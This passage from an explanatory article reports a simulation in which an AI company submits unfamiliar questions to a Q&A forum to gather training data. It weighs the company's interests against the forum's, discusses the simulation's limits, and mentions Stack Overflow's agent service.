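| At random | 37% | 14–16% |
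| The most unfamiliar questions | 25–31% | 38–50% |
| Unfamiliar questions the forum is likely to accept | 59–70% | 51–63% |

The ranges cover three small open models (Pythia and two versions of Llama 3.1). A company that considers only its own needs does worse, even by its own measure, than one that also considers the forum's preferences, because the forum rejects so many of the first company's questions.

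The AI company and the forum have a conflict of interest because the questions that would teach the model most aren't the ones people want to read. The average correlation between perplexity, which measures how unfamiliar a question is to the model, and views was −0.064, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation so close to zero means that the two sides' interests are mostly unrelated, although Fono and colleagues call them misaligned. Some questions suit both sides, so a deal is still possible. However, when the company sent only its most unfamiliar questions, the forum got fewer views than from random ones, probably because that group includes vague and very narrow questions, such as one titled "GitHub uploaded file output trouble".

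The simulation leaves out the hardest part, which is getting people to answer. It used questions that people had already posted, and view counts don't show whether an expert would spend half an hour on a problem sent by a company. Fifty questions a week would have added about 22% to Stack Overflow's total for September 2026, and they would be hard questions on a site already short of people to answer them. An AI company may also see little reason to wait for volunteers when it can pay experts and choose the questions itself.

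Stack Overflow now also runs a service for AI agents, called Stack Overflow for Agents. A ChatGPT plugin helped raise the rate at which new agents appeared there to as much as ten times its earlier level, according to EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026). A count of new agents doesn't show whether they add anything that people or models could learn from.
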